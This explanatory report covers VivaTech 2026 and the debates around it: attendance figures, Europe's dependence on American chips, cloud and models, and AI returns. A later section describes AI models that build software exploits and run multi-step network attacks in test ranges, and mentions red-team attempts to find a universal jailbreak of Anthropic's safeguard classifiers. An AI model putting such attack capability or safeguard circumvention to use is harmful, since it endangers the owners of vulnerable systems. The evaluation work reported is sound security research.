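# AI security, sovereignty and returns at VivaTech 2026, and what followed

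## What VivaTech is and what was discussed there in June 2026

VivaTech (Viva Technology) is a yearly fair in Paris where startups show their products to large companies, investors, politicians and, on the last day, the general public. Its tenth edition ran from 17 to 20 June 2026. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *Europe's AI wake-up call*, a newsletter from the American business magazine Fortune, that executives there were occupied with three practical matters: AI models that can hack, Europe's reliance on American AI, and whether companies were earning anything from their AI spending. Reliance on American AI was an especially sensitive subject because, five days before the fair opened, the US government had restricted foreign access to two new models from the American company Anthropic, which responded by withdrawing them from everyone.

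VivaTech grew out of plans for the 90th anniversary of the French advertising group Publicis, according to Maurice Lévy, who led the group for thirty years and was interviewed by Ahmed (2026) in *I had to turn down President Obama*. In 2011 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked Lévy to gather technology executives in France alongside that year's G8 summit, and Eric Schmidt, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos came. Barack Obama wanted a repeat in the United States, but Lévy declined because he expected the White House to control the agenda. Some years later, when Publicis was looking for a way to mark its anniversary, somebody in a meeting proposed finding 90 startups. About 6,500 applied. Lévy decided to invite them all, and took the idea to the financial newspaper Les Echos and to Bernard Arnault, whose luxury group LVMH owns the paper. Lévy says they launched the fair in 2016 with no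 plan and no budget. He wanted it to be a "lighthouse" that would draw entrepreneurs' attention to France.

Close to 45,000 people came that first year. Attendance reached 124,000 in 2019, dropped to 91,000 in 2022 after the pandemic, and then set a new record every year.

VivaTech's sponsors include American technology companies. VivaTech (2025) listed Google as a founding partner of the previous edition, alongside LVMH, the bank BNP Paribas, La Poste and Orange, with Amazon's cloud division, AWS, one tier below. A year later AWS (2026) called itself a founding partner too, so the title seems to indicate a level of sponsorship more than a role in starting the fair. European ministers called for less dependence on American suppliers at an event that some of those suppliers sponsor.

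### The tenth edition

VivaTech (2026) counted more than 15,000 startups, 1,155 speakers and over 4,500 exhibitors, 61% of them from abroad. The organisers moved the fair to a three-storey hall at the Porte de Versailles exhibition centre, with 70,000 square metres of space, 20,000 more than the year before. They also held a free open-air show on the Champs-Élysées on 14 June.

Each edition has a guest country. Germany followed Canada in 2026 and brought more than 200 startups and two federal ministers, Karsten Wildberger (digital affairs) and Dorothée Bär (research). India had the separate title of "AI Country Partner", and its prime minister, Narendra Modi, spoke on stage. According to Tech.eu's *VivaTech 2026 marks its 10th anniversary with a record breaking edition* (2026), the organisers built the programme around five themes: AI and productivity, cybersecurity and defence, green technology,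 space, and "deep tech", a loose term for products that come from scientific research. The slogan was "Artificial Intelligence: Impact, Not Illusion". A columnist who attended took it as a demand for measurable results after years of spectacular demonstrations, in Journal du Net's *VivaTech 2026* (2026).

### How many people came

Nolan writes in Fortune, without naming a source, that the fair drew 180,000 people. VivaTech announced on 21 June, the day after closing, that attendance had passed 200,000.

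The organisers' attendance figure is the better one for 2026, because the other, 180,000, is the 2025 count, which VivaTech published in June of that year. VivaTech (2026) used it in April to advertise the fair's growth, and in May Ahmed told Fortune's readers to expect "at least 180,000" delegates, which may be where Nolan found it. Some outlets seem to have copied other 2025 figures too. Kalak's *VivaTech 2026 in Paris highlights global race for AI leadership* reports 180,000 attendees, 14,000 startups and more than 450 speakers, all of which match the 2025 press release. The Innovator's *Key Takeaways From VivaTech 2026* (2026) gave "an estimated 180,000 attendees" on 19 June, but a later version of the same sentence has 200,000.

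The larger number deserves some caution too. Wilks (2026) reported it on opening day in *AI dominates conversations at VivaTech*, for Euronews, and Stan (2026) reported it on the morning of the third day in *VivaTech turns 10 and bets everything on AI that actually works*, so both must have been reporting a projection. BNP Paribas' *10 Years of VivaTech, 10 Trends to Watch for 2026* (2026) refers to 200,000 people going to the exhibition centre and to the Champs-Élysées, which leaves it unclear whether the total includes the open-air day. The organisers counted attendance themselves and do not explain in their release whether a person who came on three days counts once or three times.

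### Fortune's report beside the other coverage

Nolan's piece appeared on 25 June in Eye on AI, Fortune's newsletter on the AI business. She had spent the week in Paris, and the piece is based on her conversations with four executives: Peter DeSantis of Amazon, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, Aidan Gomez of the Canadian AI company Cohere, and Philippe Rambach of Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment. The first three work for companies that sell AI models or cloud computing, and only Rambach spoke as a customer. She quotes no minister, independent security researcher or European cloud provider. She does note that DeSantis, who recommended large shared data centres, works for the world's largest cloud company. The piece is good evidence of what senior people in the industry were saying that week, but four conversations can't establish that the three themes were "dominating"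 the fair, as her headline puts it.

They agree with her on sovereignty, if anything more strongly. Reuters' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France* (2026) predicted that the subject would dominate both the fair and that week's G7 summit in Évian. An AFP interview in eNCA's *Europe risks 'total irrelevance' without sovereign tech* said it overshadowed the fair. Davies's *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026) covered the French and German ministers' joint appeal, which opened the event, and The Innovator devoted most of its article to the topic.

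The theme of returns also has fair support, though French writers put it differently. FW.MEDIA's *A VIVATECH, quatre visions du futur se sont affrontées* (2026) found entrepreneurs, investors and researchers tired of "AI washing", the habit of adding the letters "AI" to an existing product. The site argued that AI was becoming a commodity, as the internet had, and that visitors had come to see what people build with it.

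Nolan's account differs most from other coverage in its attention to AI-assisted hacking. Cybersecurity was on the official programme, but this kind of hacking does not come up in Wilks's interviews on the show floor, The Innovator's takeaways, or *VivaTech*, Fabrion's (2026) long round-up for the French startup site Maddyness. Two of Nolan's four sources came from OpenAI, which was releasing hacking-capable models in stages, and Amazon, which has an enormous amount of software to defend. Events outside the fair that spring had made the subject urgent by June 2026, and her interviews probably reflect those events more than conversations at the fair.

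Humanoid robots from the Chinese firms Unitree and AgiBot drew crowds in the aisles. During a dance, two robots backed into a row of televisions and knocked two screens to the floor. Fabrion cites the consultancy Omdia, which put the number of such robots deployed around the world in 2025 at 13,000 and China's share at 87%. Nearly 200 health companies exhibited, up from 140 a year earlier. The Innovator's editor moderated a panel on AI in factories with executives from Volvo, Siemens, SAP and the French AI company Mistral, and her article presents industry as an area where Europe might still lead. Wilks asked visitors which technology worried them most and which excited them most, and the usual answer to both questions was AI.

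Modi's visit got far more attention in the general press than in Fortune. He told the audience that technology brings progress only when it is "democratized", and reporters linked this to the French idea of a "third way" for AI between the American and Chinese models. BNP Paribas says he and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, made that case together at the fair. According to Fabrion's more exact account, Macron toured the halls with Modi but did not speak on stage. He gave his speech at a reception in the presidential palace on 19 June, where he called for a "European preference" to help European firms compete.

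### Bezos on jobs

The best-known guest was Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who spoke on 17 June with Dave Limp, the head of his space company Blue Origin. Much of the talk was about space, including Bezos's plan to move polluting industry off the Earth. In the remark that was most widely quoted, he said that many people fear AI will make humans redundant, but he thought the opposite: "AI is going to create a labor shortage."

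*'AI is going to create a labor shortage'* (Gioino, 2026) reports Jeff Bezos's argument that people have an endless list of things they want to do, but practical barriers hold them back. He expects AI to lower those barriers, so people will start more projects and need more workers. Fox Business' *Jeff Bezos predicts AI will create a labor shortage* quotes him saying that we are limited by what we can do, not by what we can imagine. He had made a similar case on CNBC in May, comparing AI to a bulldozer that replaces a shovel and leaves the worker in the driver's seat.

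Gioino compares this prediction with American figures. Technology companies had cut more than 115,000 jobs by the end of May, close to the total for all of 2025, and Amazon was among those that named AI as a cause. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was removing about 16,000 US jobs a month, with young and entry-level workers hit hardest. Layoffs in one industry over five months are weak evidence about demand for labour across an economy over many years, so none of this refutes Bezos. But he did not address the layoffs, and he gave no date by which anyone could check his prediction. He also had a commercial interest in AI. Prometheus, an AI company he co-founded in November 2025 to help engineers design physical products, had raised $12 billion.

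### Terms

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An *exploit* is working code, or an input, that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner did not allow. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it protects people only once they install it. Suppose a website passes whatever a visitor types to its database without checking it. The missing check is the vulnerability. An exploit is a line of text that makes the database return every customer's password, and the patch adds the check. An attacker has to find one flaw and write an exploit, while defenders have to find the flaw, write the patch and get it onto every machine. Attackers can also study a published patch to learn where unpatched machines are weak.

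This is why Nolan's sources talked so much about timing. In a *staggered release*, an AI company gives a model with strong hacking ability to vetted defenders first and to others later or with safeguards. The aim is to give defenders a *head start*, a period in which they have better AI models than attackers.

The *AI stack* is the set of layers that an AI service needs: energy, chips, data centres, cloud computing (rented computing power), models and applications. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. Countries usually control some layers and rent the rest. In 2025 the American chip designer Nvidia offered to equip data centres in Europe. The Innovator points out that the chips and the software running on them would stay under American corporate and legal control. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, wanted Europe to invest in the whole stack, "from electricity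 to applications".

*Return on investment*, or ROI, is the gain from a spending decision, less its cost, divided by its cost. A firm that spends €1 million on AI and saves €1.2 million has earned 20%. At VivaTech people used the idea of a return for three different things:

- **The profit of a company that uses AI.** Digital Watch's *AI, sovereignty and infrastructure dominate the opening day of VivaTech 2026* reported a figure from the consultancy McKinsey: 80% of large businesses invest in AI and 6% see a measurable effect on profits.
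- **The revenue of a company that sells AI, set against what it has invested.** Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairman of the startup AMI Labs, said that the sellers are all losing money and that "the use for most people is funded by the investors", as The Next Web quotes him.
- **The productivity of a whole economy**, meaning how much people produce per hour of work. Bezos's argument depends on this one: Washington Examiner's *Bezos says AI will create labor shortages, not unemployment* (2026) gives rising productivity as his reason for expecting a shortage of workers.

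The three can move in different directions. A customer may earn a good return because the seller charges less than the service costs to run. That return would shrink if prices rose, as LeCun expects they may have to. An economy can grow more productive while the investors who paid for the technology lose their money.

### Dates, April to December 2026

The dates below for the months after June come from Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), and The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). Reuters covered the last two events in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) and *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

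| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking ability, to selected organisations only |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for restricted use |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access to both models; Anthropic withdraws them from all users |
| 16 June | France's prime minister says the domestic intelligence service will replace tools from the American firm Palantir with French ones |
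| 17–20 June | VivaTech |
| 25 June | Fortune publishes Nolan's report |
| 1 July | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 return |
| August | McKinsey finds that 37% of surveyed companies report any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before |
| 21 October | PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites, ships emergency patches for two flaws that researchers reported after AI-assisted audits |
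| Late November | The Bank of England warns that borrowing for AI is adding to financial risk |
| 3 December | The White House says six companies will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month |

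## Europe's dependence on American AI before June 2026

Europe's reliance on the United States varies widely across the layers of the AI stack. European companies make machines that every producer of advanced chips needs, but they design almost none of the chips that AI runs on. *Beware of Geeks Bearing Gifts* (Moës, Lorente and colleagues, 2026), a report for the AI governance organisation The Future Society, splits the stack into 26 components to find the gaps in the EU's position. Several of the figures below come from The Innovator's long summary of the report, which has the same title.

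### Equipment and chips

Chip-making equipment is Europe's strongest layer. The Dutch company ASML takes roughly 78% of the world's revenue from lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which the most advanced chips require and which cost more than $380 million each. The German firm Carl Zeiss makes the optics inside them. Another Dutch company, ASM International, has about 55% of the market for atomic layer deposition, a method of coating chips with extremely thin films, and Austria's EV Group has 56% of the market for bonding wafers. However, the EU has no presence in ion implanters or in several kinds of test equipment, where Japanese and American companies share the business.

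Moës and colleagues call the EU's presence in the design of advanced processors "negligible", and they found no considerable European share in GPUs, the main chips used to train AI models. Nvidia alone supplies more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to the United Nations University (UNU). Europe also has no large maker of memory chips. Two South Korean companies and one American company hold most of that market.

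Europe also depends on countries other than the United States. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*. The European Commission's *Proposal for the Chips Act 2.0*, published in June 2026 as part of a larger legislative package, described the EU as still dependent on other countries for both chip design and advanced manufacturing.

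### Computing power and the 5% figure

People often put Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at about 5%. The Innovator gives 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the United States and 14.1% for China. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a US Federal Reserve note, gives the same shares in rounder numbers and attributes them to the research group Epoch AI, with data up to July 2025.

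*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates such shares from the data its researchers could find on 500 AI supercomputers. They converted each machine's performance into a number of H100s (an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit) and added up the totals by country. The shares are based on where the machines are located, so computers in a French data centre owned by an American company count as European. The researchers think they found only 10–20% of the world's total, since companies tend not to disclose what they have. They still trust the proportions between countries because they could check them against other data.

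Two newer estimates also suggest that Europe has a small share of the world's AI computing power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, from a scenario project that wants Europe to build far more data centres, assumes a share of roughly 5% for the whole continent in 2026, down from 6–7% in early 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* announced an estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for everyone else, including Europe. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so Europeans control less than the 5% located in Europe.

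How far Europe lags behind depends on the measure, as the table shows. The table's figures for data-centre power come from *AI competitiveness* (2026), a fact sheet by the European Employers' Institute (EEI).

| Measure | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputers in the dataset, March 2025, in H100-equivalents (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | 850,000 | 110,000 | 50,000 (EU) |
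| Power capacity of all data centres, 2024 (EEI) | 48 GW | 38 GW | 16 GW |
| Share of the world's hyperscale data-centre capacity (The Innovator) | 54% | – | 15% (EU) |
| Private investment in AI, 2013–2024 (Haag) | over $470 billion | – | about $50 billion (EU) |

Europe has a third of America's data-centre capacity but a seventeenth of its AI supercomputing, partly because European sites tend to have older chips. In October 2023 only one of the EU's public cloud regions offered H100s, compared with eight in the United States. A single American machine, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips by March 2025, about four times the EU's total in the dataset.

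### Cloud and the 70% figure

BNP Paribas reports that Lutz Diederichs, who runs the bank in Germany, told an audience at VivaTech that "70% of the European cloud is in the hands of American hyperscalers", meaning very large cloud companies. He seems to have taken the number, directly or indirectly, from Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025).

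Synergy's 70% is the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in European revenue from renting out computing infrastructure and development platforms, a market worth €61 billion in 2024. It excludes finished software, such as email and office suites. The figure isn't limited to the EU, since it includes Britain, one of the two largest national markets. The Innovator puts the three companies' share in the EU alone at about 65%.

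Smaller American providers hold some of the rest of the market, so the full American share must be above 70%. European firms have about 15%, and the two largest, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each. The European share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, before the AI boom, and has stayed there. The three American companies had 72% in 2022, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers Continue to Grow but Still Lose Market Share* (2022), so their share has hardly changed since. European providers more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold.

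### Models and applications

American organisations released 50 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese organisations released 30, according to UNU. Mistral is the only European developer that analysts publicly track alongside the American leaders, and The Innovator reports that it trails them on nearly every measure, including capability and number of users. Mistral is still sizeable by European standards. *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* (Kaufmann, 2026) reports that it raised about €1.7 billion in September 2025, at a valuation of nearly €12 billion, and that ASML bought 11% of it.

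Applications are harder to judge because there are almost no reliable figures on market shares. In a 2024 McKinsey survey that mainly reached large companies, 80% of European respondents and 82% of North American ones said their organisation used AI. European companies developed few of the leading models, however, and investors have put far less money into European firms that might change this. Between 2012 and 2024, generative AI startups in the EU received $2.1 billion of venture capital, compared with $36.4 billion for those in the United States, according to OECD data cited by Haag.

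### Four kinds of harm

An American supplier could stop providing a service, by choice or on its government's orders. A US court could demand a European customer's data. The US government could block the sale of chips, or suppliers could raise their prices once customers have no easy way to leave. These risks call for different remedies, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Withdrawal of service has the clearest precedents. In October 2019 the American software company Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an executive order from the Trump administration. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) cites the case and says that customers could no longer even open PDF documents, but doesn't say how long the suspension lasted. The council's second case is Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court. The United States put him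 under sanctions in 2025, and he no longer has access to American digital services. In both cases the customer lost the service because of a political decision in Washington, not a commercial dispute. Even so, the council considers a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services, such as office software and cloud hosting, unlikely. It saw the June order against Anthropic's models as unprecedented.

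The worry about data comes more from the law than from any known incident. American cloud companies are subject to American courts even when they store a customer's files on a server in Frankfurt. European competitors use this in their marketing. Damien Lucas, who runs the French cloud company Scaleway, told The Innovator that "with us your data is safe from extraterritorial demands". He didn't name a customer who had been harmed by such a demand, and the cases that the French council describes are all withdrawals rather than demands for data.

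The United States has restricted AI chip sales to China and introduced a framework that set conditions on exports to countries other than its close allies, but it has not cut Europe off from AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* points out that the United States controls the production of AI chips and could deny them to a foreign project that threatened its lead. The documented restriction that affects European chip supply came from China. The *EU Policy Brief* (2026) from SEMI Europe, the chip industry's trade association, reports that Beijing tightened export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use.

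Price rises have been forecast, but there is no case yet. The French council writes that suppliers have so far heavily subsidised access to the best AI, and that this will probably change once OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public. Yann LeCun made a similar point at the fair. If prices rise, a company that has built its products around one supplier's model would have to pay more or rebuild them.

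### How opinion moved after June 2025

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, toured European capitals in the early summer of 2025 to sell what he called "sovereign" AI, meaning data centres that would give a country computing power within its own borders. In Paris he spoke at GTC, an Nvidia conference held alongside that year's VivaTech. He told the audience that AI was "the essential infrastructure of our time", like electricity and the internet before it, and called on Europe to show "bold leadership". The Innovator reported that he received great applause and was treated like a rock star.

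The data centres on offer would contain Nvidia's GPUs, run CUDA (Nvidia's software for programming them) and rely on cloud companies that Nvidia had certified. Nvidia uses "sovereign AI" as a sales category for projects that governments outside the United States support. These projects made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and companies rather than states seem to own most of them.

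By early 2026, the French government had decided to move its officials to Visio, a video-conferencing tool that prevents foreign access to their calls. *Get over your X*, a paper from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, argued that Donald Trump readily uses technological dependence as a weapon and that a later president would probably not change much. It recommended that the EU build "just enough" of its own capacity in space, chips, cloud and AI. The Innovator found that by the June fair, people increasingly described arrangements like Huang's as "sovereignty washing", in which a foreign company sells a product under a local label but keeps control of it.

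The views of a conference crowd, a think tank and a trade journalist are weak evidence of what Europeans in general thought. A VivaTech survey reached more people, but it also has problems.

### The VivaTech Confidence Barometer

VivaTech (2026) published the third edition of its yearly survey on 3 February. The polling company OpinionWay questioned executives in France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Spain, Italy, the Netherlands and the United States. *VivaTech Barometer*, a sponsored article in French Tech Journal by the fair's managing director, François Bitouzet, gives their number as 1,524. VivaTech commissioned the survey and promoted its results, and its revenue depends on companies' enthusiasm for technology.

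Sixty-three percent of the executives said they were concerned about a loss of sovereignty as technology advances. When they adopt a new tool, 92% would prefer a partner of their own nationality, and 47% would make that a decisive factor. The sample includes Americans, for whom a partner of the same nationality is an American company, so these figures don't show how many Europeans want to avoid American suppliers. Executives in the United States and Britain were the strictest, with 57% calling nationality decisive, while most of those in EU countries treated it as a bonus. The results on trust are more informative about Europe. In France, 63% put the most trust in European solutions, and in Germany, 61% trusted European solutions more than purely German ones.

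VivaTech calls the move towards national suppliers one of the year's most significant shifts, but gives no earlier figure for comparison. The 92% preference for home suppliers is also hard to reconcile with a cloud market in which three American companies take 70% of the revenue. Executives may well want a local partner but buy from Amazon because the local one is more expensive or less capable. Their handling of data suggests a similar gap between what they say and what they do, as 39% admitted they had shared company information with an AI tool they did not fully trust.

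Over the following twelve months, 87% of executives expected to spend more on AI, 53% of them substantially more, and 77% expected to spend more on cybersecurity. Only 17% feared a speculative bubble. The share planning to spend more on AI had fallen in France (from 88% to 82%), the United States (87% to 85%) and Spain (90% to 88%), and had risen by a point in Italy. VivaTech reads the declines as a sign that companies had moved past the hype and would now look for measurable returns, but such small changes are weak evidence for that. If OpinionWay divided its sample evenly, it questioned about 220 people per country, so even France's six-point fall could be chance. The survey also measured planned spending rather than returns.

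### Dependence that arrives as a gift

In an April 2026 report whose title plays on the Trojan Horse, Moës and colleagues argue that Europe's most serious dependencies may come without any threat. A foreign company offers to build a data centre, share access to a model or enter a partnership. Europeans accept because the offer meets a real need, and only later find that they can't easily get out.

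If a government accepts a data centre full of Nvidia chips, its engineers will write their programs in CUDA, which is made for those chips. A few years later, a cheaper chip from another company will be of little use to them, because they would have to rewrite those programs. Models create a similar dependence through what the report calls the "deployment data flywheel". Developers use data on how people use a model to improve it, and the better model attracts more users, who produce more data. Each European customer of an American model adds a little to its developer's advantage, and a European competitor with few users falls further behind.

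The paper applies this reasoning to the EU's plan for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with the computing power of 100,000 H100s. These would add capacity that Europe needs, but they would almost certainly run on American-designed chips, and possibly on American cloud software, so the dependence would move to another layer. Their scale is also modest. All five together would have the power of 500,000 H100s, about what *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected for the largest single machine in the world by June 2026.

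Moës told The Innovator that governments should examine foreign ownership of computing infrastructure at least as carefully as foreign ownership of electricity grids, negotiate AI contracts together, and have backup plans with countries such as Japan. The aim is the ability to set terms, a phrase the report takes from the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney. Moës does not want Europe to make everything itself.

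The argument about switching costs is convincing, but it is weaker on what happens when Europe turns down the gift of a data centre. If no European company builds one instead, European firms will rent the same chips in another country, and they will be just as dependent with less bargaining power.

### The case for buying American

Quality is the main reason to buy American AI. Barczentewicz argues in *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* that even a brief lead can be an enormous advantage in adversarial fields such as cybersecurity, where a defender with the second-best model may lose to an attacker with the best. He expects the disadvantage of going without the best models to grow as AI improves. He therefore wants the EU to secure access to them by making the United States depend on Europe, while reducing its own dependence where it can.

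American suppliers also have a price advantage, at least while investors keep covering part of the cost. A European competitor would pay more for power, since industrial electricity in the EU cost 158% more than in the United States in 2023. It would also face companies that invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter, which Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, calls "an impossible hill to climb" for any challenger.

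Building data centres in Europe is also slow. A new one in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris or Dublin waits seven to ten years on average for a grid connection, and few European companies have experience building at the largest scale. Europe 2031 therefore proposes letting American hyperscalers build data centres in Europe in exchange for guarantees of access and sovereignty, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. Co-author Daan Juijn said that ideally European companies would own all of these sites. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments will hesitate to restrict a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's computing power.

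Critics doubt that the bargain would work. In *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, Frederike argues that the plan depends on a chain of assumptions about AI, economics and geopolitics, and that if any fails, Europe will have spent billions deepening its dependence on three American cloud companies. The think tank interface questions whether a shortage of computing power is what holds Europe back. It argues that the Commission has paid too little attention to demand, and that new sites need either a few very large customers or many smaller ones to be worth building.

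The two sides disagree most about how much a data centre in Europe would help in a dispute with Washington. The French council accepts that it might help in negotiations, but says it would not stop the United States from switching off an American service that runs there. The council adds that an American company's guarantee would be worth little if the US government ordered the company to break it.

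## AI models that find and exploit software flaws, April to June 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too good at hacking to release to the public. Around fifty organisations got access so that they could repair their software before other AI developers had similar models. Some critics called this marketing. By the time VivaTech opened in June, outside testers had published enough results to check some of Anthropic's claims. There is strong evidence that the model was much better than earlier ones at building exploits, but weaker evidence that it was much better at finding vulnerabilities.

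### Finding a flaw and building an exploit

A person or model that finds a vulnerability may only be able to make the program crash. Building an exploit takes a further skill, because the program has to fail in a controlled way, so that it reveals a file or runs an attacker's commands.

Modern operating systems and browsers are designed to limit what an attacker can do with a single flaw, so an attacker often needs to combine several. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical post that accompanied Anthropic's announcement, reports that Mythos Preview found a number of flaws in Linux, many of which an attacker could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans, the model had not exploited any of them remotely. It had more success when it started with an ordinary user account on the machine. In nearly a dozen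 cases it combined two, three or four flaws into a working exploit.

Improvements in building exploits matter most for attack, because a flaw is of little use to an attacker who can't exploit it. Defenders can also use a working exploit to prove that a reported flaw is real.

### What Anthropic reported in April

Anthropic's researchers gave the model a program's source code in an isolated environment with no internet access and asked it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once, each focused on a different file, and started with the files that the model rated most likely to contain serious flaws. A final copy reviewed the reports and filtered out trivial ones.

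Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had been there for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash a machine remotely. The search that uncovered it took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw.

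The improvement in building exploits was larger. Carlini and colleagues had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, to exploit flaws that Mozilla had since patched in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to look for a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

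Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, other developers will end up with similar models just by making theirs better at programming. Anthropic's case for a head start depends on this prediction. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

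Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of some reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it doesn't reveal the text. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that the company had the same report in April.

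Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its eleven other named partners included Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and none were European. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

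### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic uses "Mythos-class" to describe a level of capability, and has sold models at that level under several names. Outside testers also received an early version of Mythos Preview, which caused some confusion when people compared results.

| Model | Date | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | Before 7 April | Outside testers |
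| Mythos Preview, April version | 7 April | About 50 organisations at first |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | The general public, with safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 uses classifiers, which are separate AI systems, to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When they detect either, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 came without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic described it as comparable to or somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview, at less than half the price.

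Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the public release came less than three months after the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, called it a considerable step for a lab that had initially judged such models too dangerous. As late as 2 June, a week before the launch, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had yet to develop the robust safeguards a general release would need, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge.

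Anthropic seems to have solved this by accepting less precise safeguards. It said on 9 June that they were robust enough but stricter than ideal, and that they would sometimes block harmless requests. Outside hackers had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat them for rewards without finding a "universal jailbreak", a general method for getting around them. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Three days after the launch, a US government order led Anthropic to take both models offline, so the safeguards had hardly any public use before the fair.

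### The AI Security Institute's tests

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the most informative outside tests of whether Claude Mythos Preview could carry out an attack. The tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

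Each challenge tests a separate skill, but a real attacker has to move through a network one machine at a time, so AISI built "cyber ranges", simulated networks with a planned route of attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 steps, followed by Opus 4.6 with 16. Each run had a limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and AISI expected a higher limit to bring better results.

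The early version failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site. It got stuck in the network's office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial machinery.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With so few runs, luck could explain the rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones". Completing "Cooling Tower" is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had done it before. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released to the public in April, completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 runs, the same as the early Mythos Preview.

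All of these attacks targeted small networks with nobody defending them. AISI had given the model access to the network and told it to attack, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms that would have alerted a real security team. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

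The institute also estimated how quickly such abilities were growing. It worked out how long a human expert would need for each task in a separate set, then found the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, this was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the figure for the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its previous estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above that trend, but AISI couldn't measure by how much, because only six of its tasks took a human eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

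### Epoch AI's review

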